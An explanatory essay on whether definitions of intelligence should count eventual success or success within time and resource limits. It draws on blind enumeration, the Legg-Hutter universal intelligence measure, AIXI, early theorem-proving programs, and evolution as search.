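# Solvable in Principle or Solvable in Time: Two Ways to Define Intelligence

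## What is the difference between solving a problem in principle and solving it in time?

Most definitions of intelligence in artificial intelligence research refer to solving problems or reaching goals, but they differ in how they treat time. Under some, an agent (anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program) can solve a problem if it would eventually find the answer, however long that took. Others require the agent to find the answer within some limit or with an acceptable use of resources. The difference hardly matters for easy problems, but an agent that would eventually solve a hard one may need many times the age of the universe to do so. A definition therefore has to specify which standard it uses.

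### Two tables and a list of quarrels

A host has two tables and six dinner guests: Ann, Ben, Carl, Dora, Emil and Fay. Six pairs have quarrelled: Ann and Ben, Ben and Carl, Carl and Dora, Dora and Emil, Emil and Fay, and Ann and Dora. The problem is to seat everyone so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table.

Each guest can sit at either of two tables, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 ways to seat them. Each way is a candidate answer, and together they make up the search space. A checker is a procedure that determines whether a proposed answer is correct. Here it checks that no pair on the list of quarrels shares a table. Only two candidates pass. One seats Ann, Carl and Emil at the first table and Ben, Dora and Fay at the second, and the other swaps the two groups.

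A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without using judgement. A computing step is one elementary operation, such as comparing two entries in a list. Counting steps measures how much work a program does, regardless of the machine's speed. Converting steps into seconds requires knowing how many steps the machine performs per second.

Computer scientists usually measure the size of a search space in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, or how many times one must double 1 to reach that number. Sixty-four candidates make 6 bits, one for each guest, and a million make about 20. The number of bits need not be whole, so 100 candidates make about 6.6 bits. Each bit of information cuts the space in half. Once the host decides that Ann sits at the first table, 32 of the 64 candidates remain.

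The crudest program for the puzzle writes out all 64 seatings in a fixed order and runs the checker on each until one passes. This is called blind enumeration because it uses no information from earlier failures. If the first seating fails because Ann and Ben are together, the program will still try every other seating that puts them together.

### What "can solve it" might mean

Someone who says that an agent can solve a problem may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the problem is solvable in principle, which means that some procedure solves it in a finite number of steps, however large. This claim is about the problem and not about any particular agent. It holds for every problem with a finite search space and a checker that always finishes, because trying every candidate in turn is such a procedure. Some problems are not solvable even in principle. Alan Turing showed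 in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running.

A stronger claim is that this agent, using the procedure it actually has, would finish if it had unlimited time. Suppose Ben and Dora start at different tables, and a program's only rule is to move Ann to the other table whenever she is sitting with someone she has quarrelled with. Ann has quarrelled with both of them, so the program moves her back and forth forever. The puzzle is solvable in principle, but this program will never solve it, even on a faster machine.

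The strongest claim is that this agent finishes before a stated limit, which may be a number of steps or an amount of clock time. The limit has to be stated because a program that takes an hour meets a limit of one day but not a limit of one minute. A problem solvable within such a limit is solvable in bounded time. If the limit is in clock time, the result also depends on the hardware, since the same program may meet the limit on a new machine but not on an old one.

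An agent that finishes before the limit would also finish with unlimited time, and if it would finish at all, then a procedure exists. Neither inference holds in reverse. The standard example is chess, which is finite, so a program that works through every continuation to the end will pick the right move. But it may take 10^50 times too long, as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian estimated in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call the property of eventually returning the right choice "calculative rationality". Whether the program "can play perfect chess" depends on whether the speaker means with unlimited time or within a time limit.

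### How fast the gap opens

With six guests, nobody would notice the difference between a good method and a bad one. The difference grows with the number of guests because each extra guest doubles the number of possible seatings, so *n* guests give 2^*n* seatings. Growth that multiplies by a fixed factor for every unit added is called exponential.

The host has a better method. She seats Ann at the first table, then goes down the list of quarrels. Whenever one person in a pair has a seat and the other doesn't, she puts the other at the opposite table. She repeats this sweep for as long as it seats somebody new. If a sweep seats nobody and guests are still standing, she seats any one of them and carries on. At the end, she runs the checker once, and if it finds a quarrel at either table, no seating works. Every sweep leads to at least one more guest being seated, so about *n* sweeps are enough,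 and a list of pairs drawn from *n* people has fewer than *n*²/2 entries. The whole job therefore takes fewer than *n*³ steps, give or take some bookkeeping. A method is called polynomial if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*.

The table compares the two methods. It assumes the blind method can do 10^18 checks a second. This is a generous assumption, because the fastest supercomputers perform roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and each check takes many operations.

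| Guests (*n*) | Seatings (2^*n*) | Time to check them all | Steps for the better method (*n*³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | a trillionth of a second | 8,000 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | about a second | 216,000 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | two weeks | 512,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years | 1 million |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 5 × 10^34 years | 8 million |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. With the better method, an ordinary laptop running a billion steps a second would work out the seating for the 200 guests in under a hundredth of a second.

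Faster hardware does little for the blind method. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more guests in the same time, because each added guest doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The same machine lets the polynomial method handle ten times as many guests. This is why computer scientists tend to treat polynomial methods as practical and exponential ones as hopeless. The distinction is rough, because a method that needs *n*^50 steps is polynomial but useless, and an exponential method can work well for 20 guests.

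If the host adds a third table, the puzzle looks much the same and the checker does not change, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every list of quarrels. The problem is still solvable in principle by the same blind enumeration as before.

### McCarthy and Hayes's two parts of intelligence

The distinction has existed under different names since almost the start of artificial intelligence. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy, who named the field, and Patrick Hayes, a philosopher and computer scientist, wanted a definition of intelligence that a programmer could work from. They proposed that an entity is intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information when it needs it, and can carry out the tasks that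 its goals demand and its body permits. They divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow, and a heuristic part, which is the mechanism that uses this information to find the solution and decide what to do.

In the seating puzzle, the list of quarrels and the rule against sharing a table belong to the epistemological part. Together they determine which seatings are right, even if no one ever finds one. Finding a right seating is the heuristic part.

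McCarthy and Hayes illustrated this distinction with two imaginary programs. Their "reasoning program" has to discover a strategy and prove that it will work. Their "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", just checks the steps of a proof that the experimenter gives it. Their paper was only about building the Missouri program.

In the 1969 paper, a representation is epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. A description of the world as a swarm of particles fails this test, since nobody could use it to record that John is at home. A representation is heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning that goes on in solving a problem, a notion that McCarthy and Hayes called tentative. Later writers often describe the distinction as one between what a system can do in principle and what it can do in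 practice. This does not quite match the 1969 definitions, neither of which mentions speed.

Eight years later, McCarthy (1977) added speed to the distinction in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a robot with a database of sentences. Its observations enter as new sentences, all other new sentences are deduced from earlier ones, and the robot emits X whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears. A theory is epistemologically inadequate for a goal if no program for choosing deductions, however fast, could reach the goal by deductions the theory allows. A theory that passes this test is still heuristically inadequate if no program running at a reasonable speed could reach the goal, however the facts are represented. This version does fit Russell and Subramanian's later description, "capability in principle rather than in practice". But both of McCarthy's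 tests concern whether *some* program could succeed with a theory, not whether any particular agent has that program.

McCarthy wanted the epistemological part done first. He thought most formalisms of the day would fail at general intelligence however fast they ran, because nobody had yet worked out how to express ordinary knowledge about things like simultaneous events or the shapes of objects. A faster search can't find a solution if the theory lacks the necessary facts. He also expected that one good account of the facts could serve many different search methods, and he thought that in such a difficult science it was worth separating any part that could be worked on alone.

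Russell and Subramanian judged that McCarthy was probably right about the early stages of the field, but they thought AI as a whole had pursued answers that were correct in principle for a less flattering reason: the field began before anyone had proved formal results about intractable problems, which require computation that grows too fast for any machine. This explanation fits the 1950s, when McCarthy first described a program of this kind. It fits his 1977 lecture less well, because the theory of intractability was several years old by then and he still put the epistemological part first.

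Early AI laboratories also cared about speed. McCarthy and Hayes complained that most work until then had gone into the heuristic part, and McCarthy made the same remark decades later in his glossary *A Lot of Concepts*. He gave the example of chess programs, whose designers took the representation of the board for granted and worked on the search. The theory started from capability in principle, but people who wrote programs had to care about time because they had to wait for the output.

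### Definitions with and without time

Attempts to define intelligence show the same split. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and their own colleagues. They concluded that the definitions commonly treat intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with an environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarized these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had already turned the idea into a mathematical measure, universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight.

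That sentence does not limit how much computing the agent may do before it acts. Several entries in the collection do refer to time or resources. A statement signed by 52 experts includes the ability to "learn quickly", and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote of appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". The list of common features omits these references.

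Two other entries emphasise time. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals". Like Legg and Hutter's definition, this one refers to goals, but it makes intelligence depend on how well an agent uses limited resources to achieve them. Taken literally, the word "optimally" sets a severe standard, since hardly any agent makes the best possible use of its resources.

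The other definition comes from Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two leading figures in expert systems, which are programs that solve specialist problems with rules taken from human experts. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) defines intelligence as "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in a search space that looks immense to observers beforehand. This definition requires only an adequate solution, whereas Kurzweil's requires optimal use of resources. It sets no specific time limit for "rapidly". Lenat and Feigenbaum also admitted that the apparent immensity of the search space depends on the observer not knowing what the solver knows.

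Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum had helped build at Stanford to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound with the formula C20H43N, the geometry of space alone allowed 42,867,912 ways of connecting the atoms, a search space of about 25 bits. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum, which records the weights of a molecule's fragments, left 1,284,792, and general chemistry left 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, a measurement that reveals which atoms sit near which, left only one. By this count, the last set of rules supplied about 20 of the 25 bits.

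Lenat and Feigenbaum credited Dendral with intelligence because it turned a huge search space into a tiny one. They remarked that one could get the same speed-up for a blind search by using 43 million processors, perhaps by 1995, or could have talked to chemists in 1965 and written down what they knew. At the 10^18 checks a second in the table above, a machine could check all 43 million candidates in less than a billionth of a second. A space that seemed huge in 1965 may not seem huge now, so whether a program counts as intelligent under their definition depends on the hardware available to the person judging it.

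The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared these three definitions in a 2008 essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, and found Lenat and Feigenbaum's the closest to his own idea of intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. The definitions differ over whether efficiency matters. Suppose two agents would solve exactly the same problems given unlimited time, but one needs a minute for each problem and the other needs 10^34 years. Legg and Hutter's definition gives no reason to rank one above the other unless something in the environment cuts the slower agent off. Kurzweil's and Lenat and Feigenbaum's definitions rank the faster agent far higher. Are the two agents equally intelligent, with one merely slow, or is solving problems in time part of intelligence?

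## Why does a definition without time limits rank blind enumeration highest?

Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems". Legg and Hutter (2007) quote this in *Universal Intelligence*, among several definitions that do not mention time. If eventual success counts as solving a problem, a program that only tries one candidate after another solves every problem in a very large class, so no agent can do better on that class.

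### The argument

Without time limits, the definition makes an agent's intelligence depend only on which problems it would eventually solve, given unlimited time and memory. The argument works for any way of scoring this set of problems, such as counting them or giving harder ones more weight, as long as solving an additional problem never lowers the score.

The other premise is that blind enumeration eventually finds any finite answer that exists, provided there is a checker. Any finite answer, such as a seating plan, a proof or a chess move, can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. The program tries the two strings of length 1, then the four of length 2, then the eight of length 3, and so on. Fewer than 2^(*k*+1) strings have length *k* or less, so the program reaches a correct answer of *k* bits in fewer than 2^(*k*+1) checks. This number may be enormous, but it is finite, and each check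 takes a finite time. The seating puzzle has a finite search space, but enumeration also works in an infinite one, because only finitely many strings come before any particular answer.

The enumerator solves every problem in this class that has an answer, and no agent can solve one that doesn't. The enumerator therefore solves every problem in the class that any other agent solves, so no agent can score higher.

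Blind enumeration works even if the checker never finishes on wrong candidates. Suppose the problem is to find an input on which a given program stops. The enumerator can check an input by running the program on it, but on a bad input the program runs forever, so an enumerator that ran the checks one at a time would never get to the next candidate. It can avoid this by interleaving the checks, a method called dovetailing. It runs one step of the first check, then one step each of the first two, then one step each of the first three, and so on. Every check eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so a correct answer will pass if there is one.

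By the same reasoning, many agents tie for first place, no matter how much they differ in speed. A program that tries the candidates in a different order gets the same score, and so does one that waits a million years between checks. Random guessing also ties if every string has a fixed, nonzero chance of coming up on each guess, because it then eventually finds a correct answer with probability 1. A brilliant, immortal mathematician who falls back on enumeration whenever she runs out of ideas ranks no higher than these programs, and if she gives up on even one problem that has an answer, she ranks below the random guesser.

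### The British Museum algorithm and the Logic Theorist

In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon compared the Logic Theorist, a program that searched selectively for proofs in elementary logic, with a blind method called the British Museum algorithm. They took the theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The algorithm's name alludes to the joke that monkeys at typewriters would in time produce all the books in the British Museum.

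A proof in logic is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom (a statement accepted without proof), an earlier theorem, or follows from previous statements by fixed rules. A machine can check a proof line by line, which was the job of McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program. The British Museum algorithm generates proofs, shortest first. It applies the rules to the axioms in every permitted way, then to the results, until it produces the target theorem. Since every theorem has a finite proof, the algorithm eventually finds one.

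The Logic Theorist instead tries a few techniques that its designers thought promising, works on subproblems, and gives up after a while if nothing succeeds. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Chapter 2 of *Principia*, or 73 per cent. It ran on the JOHNNIAC, a computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others one to five minutes, and a few 15 to 45 minutes.

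The program kept each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, but failed with only the axioms. When Newell and colleagues gave it the axioms and one well-chosen earlier theorem, it succeeded after fifteen minutes.

They estimated that their best exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. For Theorem 2.45, which took the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, they estimated thousands of years. The logician Hao Wang quoted the passage containing this estimate in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) in order to attack the passage.

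Wang thought it hardly fair to argue for selective search by comparing it with such an inefficient algorithm. His own program for the IBM 704 computer was also certain to find a proof of every theorem in this part of logic, but it worked backwards from the theorem. Theorem 2.45, for example, states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The program rewrites this as "if P, then P or Q" and then removes the "or", which leaves P on both sides of the implication and completes the proof. Every step removes one logical connective (a word like "not" or "or"), so the process must end in either a proof or a counterexample. The program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, and spent most of that time reading the input and printing the results.

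| Program | Time for Theorem 2.45 | Theorems it would eventually prove, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| British Museum algorithm | thousands of years (estimate) | 52 |
| Logic Theorist | 12 minutes | at most 51 |
| Wang's program | less than a quarter of a second, without input and output | 52 |

The Logic Theorist gets "at most 51" because most of its 14 failures happened when it ran out of time or space, and it might have proved some of those theorems with more of both. But its designers knew of one theorem it could never prove, and they believed there was another. The British Museum algorithm would eventually prove both. A definition that ignores time therefore ranks the algorithm as more intelligent than the Logic Theorist and equal to Wang's program, although the algorithm's time for Theorem 2.45 and that of Wang's program differ by a factor of more than 10^11. Very little of that difference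 comes from the different computers they would have run on.

### What the argument needs

The argument only covers problems that have a checker, a finite answer, and attempts that are free and reversible.

Many practical problems have no checker. Hutter (2003) pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing would make it trivial to play perfect chess or solve the three-table version of the seating puzzle, which belongs to a class of hard problems called NP-complete. Driving a car or surviving in nature would not become trivial, because even defining these problems properly is a challenge. An enumerator could list every possible program for driving a car, but it would have no test for when to stop.

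Prediction has a similar difficulty. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but Legg and Hutter give a formula that fits all four numbers and makes the next one 58: 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, where *k* is the position in the sequence. A checker that compares a rule with the four known numbers will accept both this formula and 2*k*. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, as Occam's razor recommends. An enumerator that tries rules in an arbitrary order may find the formula that gives 58 first.

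An infinite answer causes a different problem. For example, no program can finish writing out all the digits of π. One could instead ask for a finite program that generates them, but comparing its output with the known digits would never establish that all the later digits are right.

The argument also doesn't cover undecidable problems, such as Turing's question of whether a program ever stops. Another example is whether a statement in the predicate calculus, the logic of "every" and "some", is a theorem. An enumerator of proofs will eventually find a proof if the statement is a theorem, but otherwise it will search forever without establishing that the answer is "no".

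Another agent can therefore outrank the enumerator on these questions. Wang described a procedure that also disproves false candidates within a limited part of the predicate calculus, and to his surprise this part contained every predicate-calculus theorem in *Principia*. But no program ranks first, even in a tie, because any program that never gives a wrong answer leaves at least one non-theorem undecided, and adding the answer for that case always produces a better program.

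The argument also requires that a failed attempt carries no penalty and that the agent can try again. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, the agent has two actions, and its first choice determines whether it receives a reward in every future round or never receives one. The first action leads to the rewards in one version of the problem, and the second action does in the other. The agent cannot try both, so without further information it cannot be sure of succeeding. If a signpost is added that shows the right action, an agent that reads it will succeed in both versions, while one that always starts with the first action will still succeed in only one.

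When an attempt can't be undone, a single success or failure is also poor evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets a note only by answering "Yes". An intelligent player soon learns to say "Yes" every time, but doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern may say "No" in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, so their measure averages over many environments.

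### The universal intelligence formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*.

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In the formula, π is the agent's way of choosing actions, a function that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.

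The environment μ also assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The set *E* contains every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. A game, a puzzle or a school test can each be an environment, because rewards define the goal.

*V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, counted from the first cycle. It lies between 0 and 1. If an environment gives less reward for late successes than for early ones, an agent that needs many attempts will have a lower *V*.

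*K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while most irregular strings of the same length have no description much shorter than themselves. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment about one millionth. This builds Occam's razor into the measure, because agents that expect simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

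No program can calculate *K* in every case, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

### Why trial and error scores low

The seating puzzle can serve as an environment. The agent sees the list of quarrels and announces one of the 64 seatings with each action. If its *k*-th announcement is correct, it gets a reward of 2^(−*k*) and the game ends. A wrong announcement earns nothing. The host from the puzzle works out the answer before she speaks, so she is right on her first attempt and earns 1/2.

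An agent that announces seatings at random has a 2 in 64 chance of being right each time, so its expected reward is 1/33, about 0.03. An agent that announces them in a fixed order may do even worse. For example, it might write each seating as six digits, one per guest in alphabetical order, with 0 for the first table and 1 for the second, and count up from 000000. It would then reach the correct seating 010101 on its 22nd attempt and earn 2^(−22), about one four-millionth.

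Both of these agents would score the same as the host if only eventual success counted, since each finds a correct seating in the end (the random one with probability 1). Here they score far lower because each wrong attempt halves the remaining reward.

Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random below all others except those actively trying to do badly. It may do well in environments that reward every agent, but it doesn't exploit even the simplest regularity, and it is no more likely to repeat an action after it succeeds. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards ranks higher. This learner also ranks above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue can't use simple patterns outside chess.

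Another agent could go through the same fixed list of seatings internally, running the checker on each one and saying nothing until it finds one that passes, which it then announces. It would earn 1/2, the same as the host. With 200 guests, this agent would need about 5 × 10^34 years before it spoke, even at 10^18 checks a second. Its reward would still be 1/2, because the formula counts turns, not the time between them.

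### AIXI and enumeration inside the agent

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the measure. Hutter introduces the idea with an easy case, in which an agent knows exactly how its environment will respond to every action and lives for a fixed number of cycles. The agent can work through every possible sequence of actions in advance, add up the rewards for each and choose the best. With two possible actions and a life of 200 cycles, there are 2^200 sequences. Hutter doesn't consider this solution remarkable, because most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment.

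AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to consider every computable environment that might be the real one. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It gives every hypothesis about the environment a starting weight of 2^(−*K*) and adjusts the weights to fit what it has seen so far.
2. It goes through the possible future actions and the responses that each hypothesis predicts, and calculates the expected total reward, assuming that it will continue to choose the best action after each response.
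3. It takes the action with the highest expected total, waits for the response and starts again.

The agent has to look beyond the next reward because the best immediate choice can be a bad one overall. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. In cycle *k*, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−*k*−4), and climbing earns nothing. After climbing, the agent slides down in the next cycle and earns 2^(−(*k*+1)). An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, although climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice.

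AIXI scores highest because it chooses its actions to maximize the sum of expected rewards across environments, weighted by simplicity, and the formula scores agents by this same sum. AIXI doesn't necessarily do best in every environment. In HeavenHell, for example, it can choose wrongly like any other agent.

Exhaustive thinking also can't replace information that the agent doesn't have. In another of Hutter's examples, OnlyOne, exactly one of *N* possible answers earns a reward, and nothing indicates which, so an agent can only try them one after another. Whatever order it chooses, there is a version of the problem in which its first *N* − 1 answers are all wrong. In the worst case, then, no agent, including AIXI, does better than one that tries answers blindly. In the seating environment, by contrast, the list of quarrels gives an agent all the information it needs to find the answer before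 it acts.

### What the argument proves about each definition

Within its conditions, the argument is decisive against definitions based on eventual success. Anyone who holds such a definition must either accept that the British Museum algorithm is more intelligent than the Logic Theorist or add a requirement besides eventually finding the answer. Making the problems harder doesn't help, because the enumerator still solves any that have finite answers and checkers.

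The argument proves less about universal intelligence. That measure does not rank blind trial and error highest, since an agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. No real enumerator comes first either. The top-ranked agent is AIXI, which no one could run however long they waited, because it would have to compare infinitely many hypotheses using weights that no program can calculate in every case. Hutter calls it only "asymptotically computable", which means that a program could approximate it more and more closely but never compute it exactly.

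But fast and slow agents still tie, because the formula depends on the actions an agent chooses and not on how it arrives at them. Exhaustive enumeration therefore doesn't lower an agent's score if the agent does it internally, before it acts. Legg and Hutter left computing resources out on purpose. They pointed out that their measure still reflects one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns quickly from past data scores higher than one that learns slowly.

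## Does evolution count as intelligent if time is ignored?

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains without a designer, but it took billions of years. People who think the definition of intelligence should include time often cite evolution as an example. If only results counted, they argue, evolution would be as intelligent as a human engineer. The argument works best if evolution resembles blind enumeration, which eventually finds every answer. But evolution is far faster than blind enumeration on some problems and may never solve others.

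### Natural selection as a search

One can describe natural selection as a search through possible genomes. A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a sequence of four kinds of chemical units called bases. Copying errors, called mutations, create new candidates, and in many species the mixing of two parents' genes does too. Each candidate is tested by whether the organism survives and reproduces. Because offspring inherit their parents' DNA, the next round starts from the candidates that passed.

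In biology, fitness is an organism's success at reproducing. Biologists picture evolution's search as a walk across a fitness landscape, where each point is a genome, its height is its fitness, and its neighbours are the genomes one mutation away. A local peak is a genome fitter than all its neighbours, though higher peaks may exist elsewhere.

Unlike the checker in the seating puzzle, this test measures degrees of success, so one genome can be slightly better than another. It also measures only reproduction. Solving the seating puzzle doesn't help a bacterium reproduce, so bacterial evolution would never solve it.

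Describing evolution as a search also leaves out that the space being searched changes. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* gives the origin of animals as an example. Animal genomes are about twice as large as those of their ancestors, and many animal proteins contain new parts or new arrangements of parts.

### The argument from 10^44 experiments

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky argued that a definition of intelligence has to account for resources somehow, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as humans. He thought human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products far superior to anything in biology.

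That number is close to an upper limit on how many bacteria have ever lived. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) assume that bacteria have existed for 3.5 billion years and divide every 20 to 30 minutes, which allows at most about 10^14 generations. The Earth holds roughly 10^30 bacteria at any time, and multiplying the two gives a limit of about 10^44. Most bacteria divide much more slowly, and most divisions produce an exact copy of the parent, so evolution has tried far fewer different genomes.

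In *Optimization*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky called evolution "stupid by human standards, even though we can't yet build a butterfly". If we looked only at results so far, we would have to rank evolution above human engineers in at least some fields, as the butterfly shows. Yudkowsky ranks it below them because he would divide what a process achieves by the resources it uses, and engineers use so much less time and material.

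He offers a reason to believe his claim, even though nobody can give engineers 3.85 billion years to test it. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves slowly from each point to a neighbouring one, while a person can measure the slope's steepness and curvature and then jump much closer to the goal.

### Why evolution is not blind enumeration

If evolution were blind enumeration, 10^44 trials would be enough to go through every DNA sequence of only 73 bases, since each base is one of four letters. Chatterjee and colleagues put the average bacterial gene at about 1,000 bases and the average human gene at about 3,000. There are about 10^602 sequences of 1,000 bases, so the trials would cover about one part in 10^558 of them.

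Many different sequences may do the same job, though, so a blind search has a good chance of success if at least one sequence in 10^44 works. David Bartel and Jack Szostak, for example, found a new catalyst in a pool of random RNA, a close relative of DNA. Chatterjee and colleagues mention this experiment and accept that a blind search can find short sequences this way, but they don't think it can explain long ones in general.

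The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known illustration of the alternative in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters, including the spaces. With 26 letters and a space, 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, strings of this length are possible. A machine that checked 10^18 strings a second would need almost 400 trillion years to check them all.

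Dawkins's program started with a random string and copied it many times with occasional errors. It then picked the copy that most resembled the target and used it as the parent of the next generation. It reached the target in 43 generations on the first run, and in 64 and 41 on two further runs.

A simpler version of the program shows why this is so fast. At each try, it picks one character at random, replaces it with a random character, and keeps the change unless the string gets worse. When *k* characters are still wrong, a try corrects one of them with probability *k*/28 × 1/27, so the average wait for the next correction is 756/*k* tries. Even if every character is wrong at the start, these average waits add up to only about 3,000 tries. The blind method has to get all 28 characters right in the same try, so the chances for each character multiply to (1/27)²⁸.

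The program can do this only because it selects strings that are partly right. If it could test only whether the whole phrase was right, it would have no basis for choosing among wrong strings and would again need something like 10^40 tries. Dawkins warned that the example was misleading in one respect, because real evolution has no distant target. His program shows how much cumulative selection can achieve when small improvements lead to the goal, but not how often they do so in nature.

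### Searching on flat ground

Chatterjee and colleagues studied the case in which getting closer to a new function brings no advantage. In their basic model, a cluster of target sequences performs the function and all other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random, without selection to guide it toward the targets. They proved that unless the cluster is extremely broad, the expected time to find it grows exponentially with sequence length, even if the population starts only a few mutations away.

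Being close doesn't help much because most mutations lead away from the target. Suppose 10 bases in a sequence of 1,000 are wrong. A random mutation has a 99 per cent chance of changing a correct base and a 1 per cent chance of changing a wrong one, and only one of the three possible replacements for a wrong base is correct. A mutation away from the target is therefore about 300 times as likely as one towards it. The two become equally likely only when three quarters of the bases are wrong, as in a typical random sequence.

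Searching with many populations at once doesn't solve the problem, and mixing the genes of two parents speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length. Since evolution does produce new functions, Chatterjee and colleagues proposed a mechanism that would shorten the search. In this "regeneration process", gene duplication or a similar event keeps producing new copies of a sequence that is already close to the target. Most copies drift away from the target, but new ones replace them. If a copy of 1,000 bases needs two particular changes, the chance that its first two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. For a fixed number of changes, the number of copies needed grows only as a polynomial in the sequence's length.

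In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) argued that the exponential result came from assuming a flat fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape with one peak, a population finds the peak in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the genome's length, because it can improve many positions in parallel. He thought the paper's argument was circular, since it amounted to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. Wilke also cited an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA (DNA that doesn't describe a protein) since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

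Wilke is right that a theorem about flat landscapes can't establish how common they are, but his summary is a little unfair, since Chatterjee and colleagues also found exponential times on one type of landscape with a slope outside the target. The same evolutionary process can take logarithmic or exponential time, depending on the landscape, so neither side's mathematics gives a single speed for evolution.

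### Peaks that take too long to climb

A continuous upward slope doesn't guarantee a quick search either. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) questioned the common assumption that a population soon reaches a local peak if its environment stays the same.

If time is ignored, evolution counts as intelligent on the simplest fitness landscapes. On these landscapes, each of *n* genes has a better and a worse version regardless of what the other genes are. Each beneficial mutation therefore corrects one gene permanently, and the population reaches the best combination after at most *n* of them.

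The climb gets longer when genes affect each other. Suppose a population has genes A, B and C switched off, and the peak has A and B on and C off. Switching on A or B alone is harmful, so the population can't reach the peak directly. But it may be able to switch on C, then B, then A, and then switch C off again, with each step an improvement. That route takes four changes to reach a peak two changes away.

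Kaznatcheev proved that such detours can become enormous. He used a standard model in which each gene's effect on fitness depends on a few other genes. Even when it depends on only two others, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path has a length exponential in *n*. He also showed that the climb can be long on landscapes with only one peak and a short uphill path to it from everywhere. On some of these, a population that takes random beneficial mutations will almost certainly miss the short path and climb for a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, which announced Kaznatcheev's later paper in *Genetics*, compares such a mountain to a maze.

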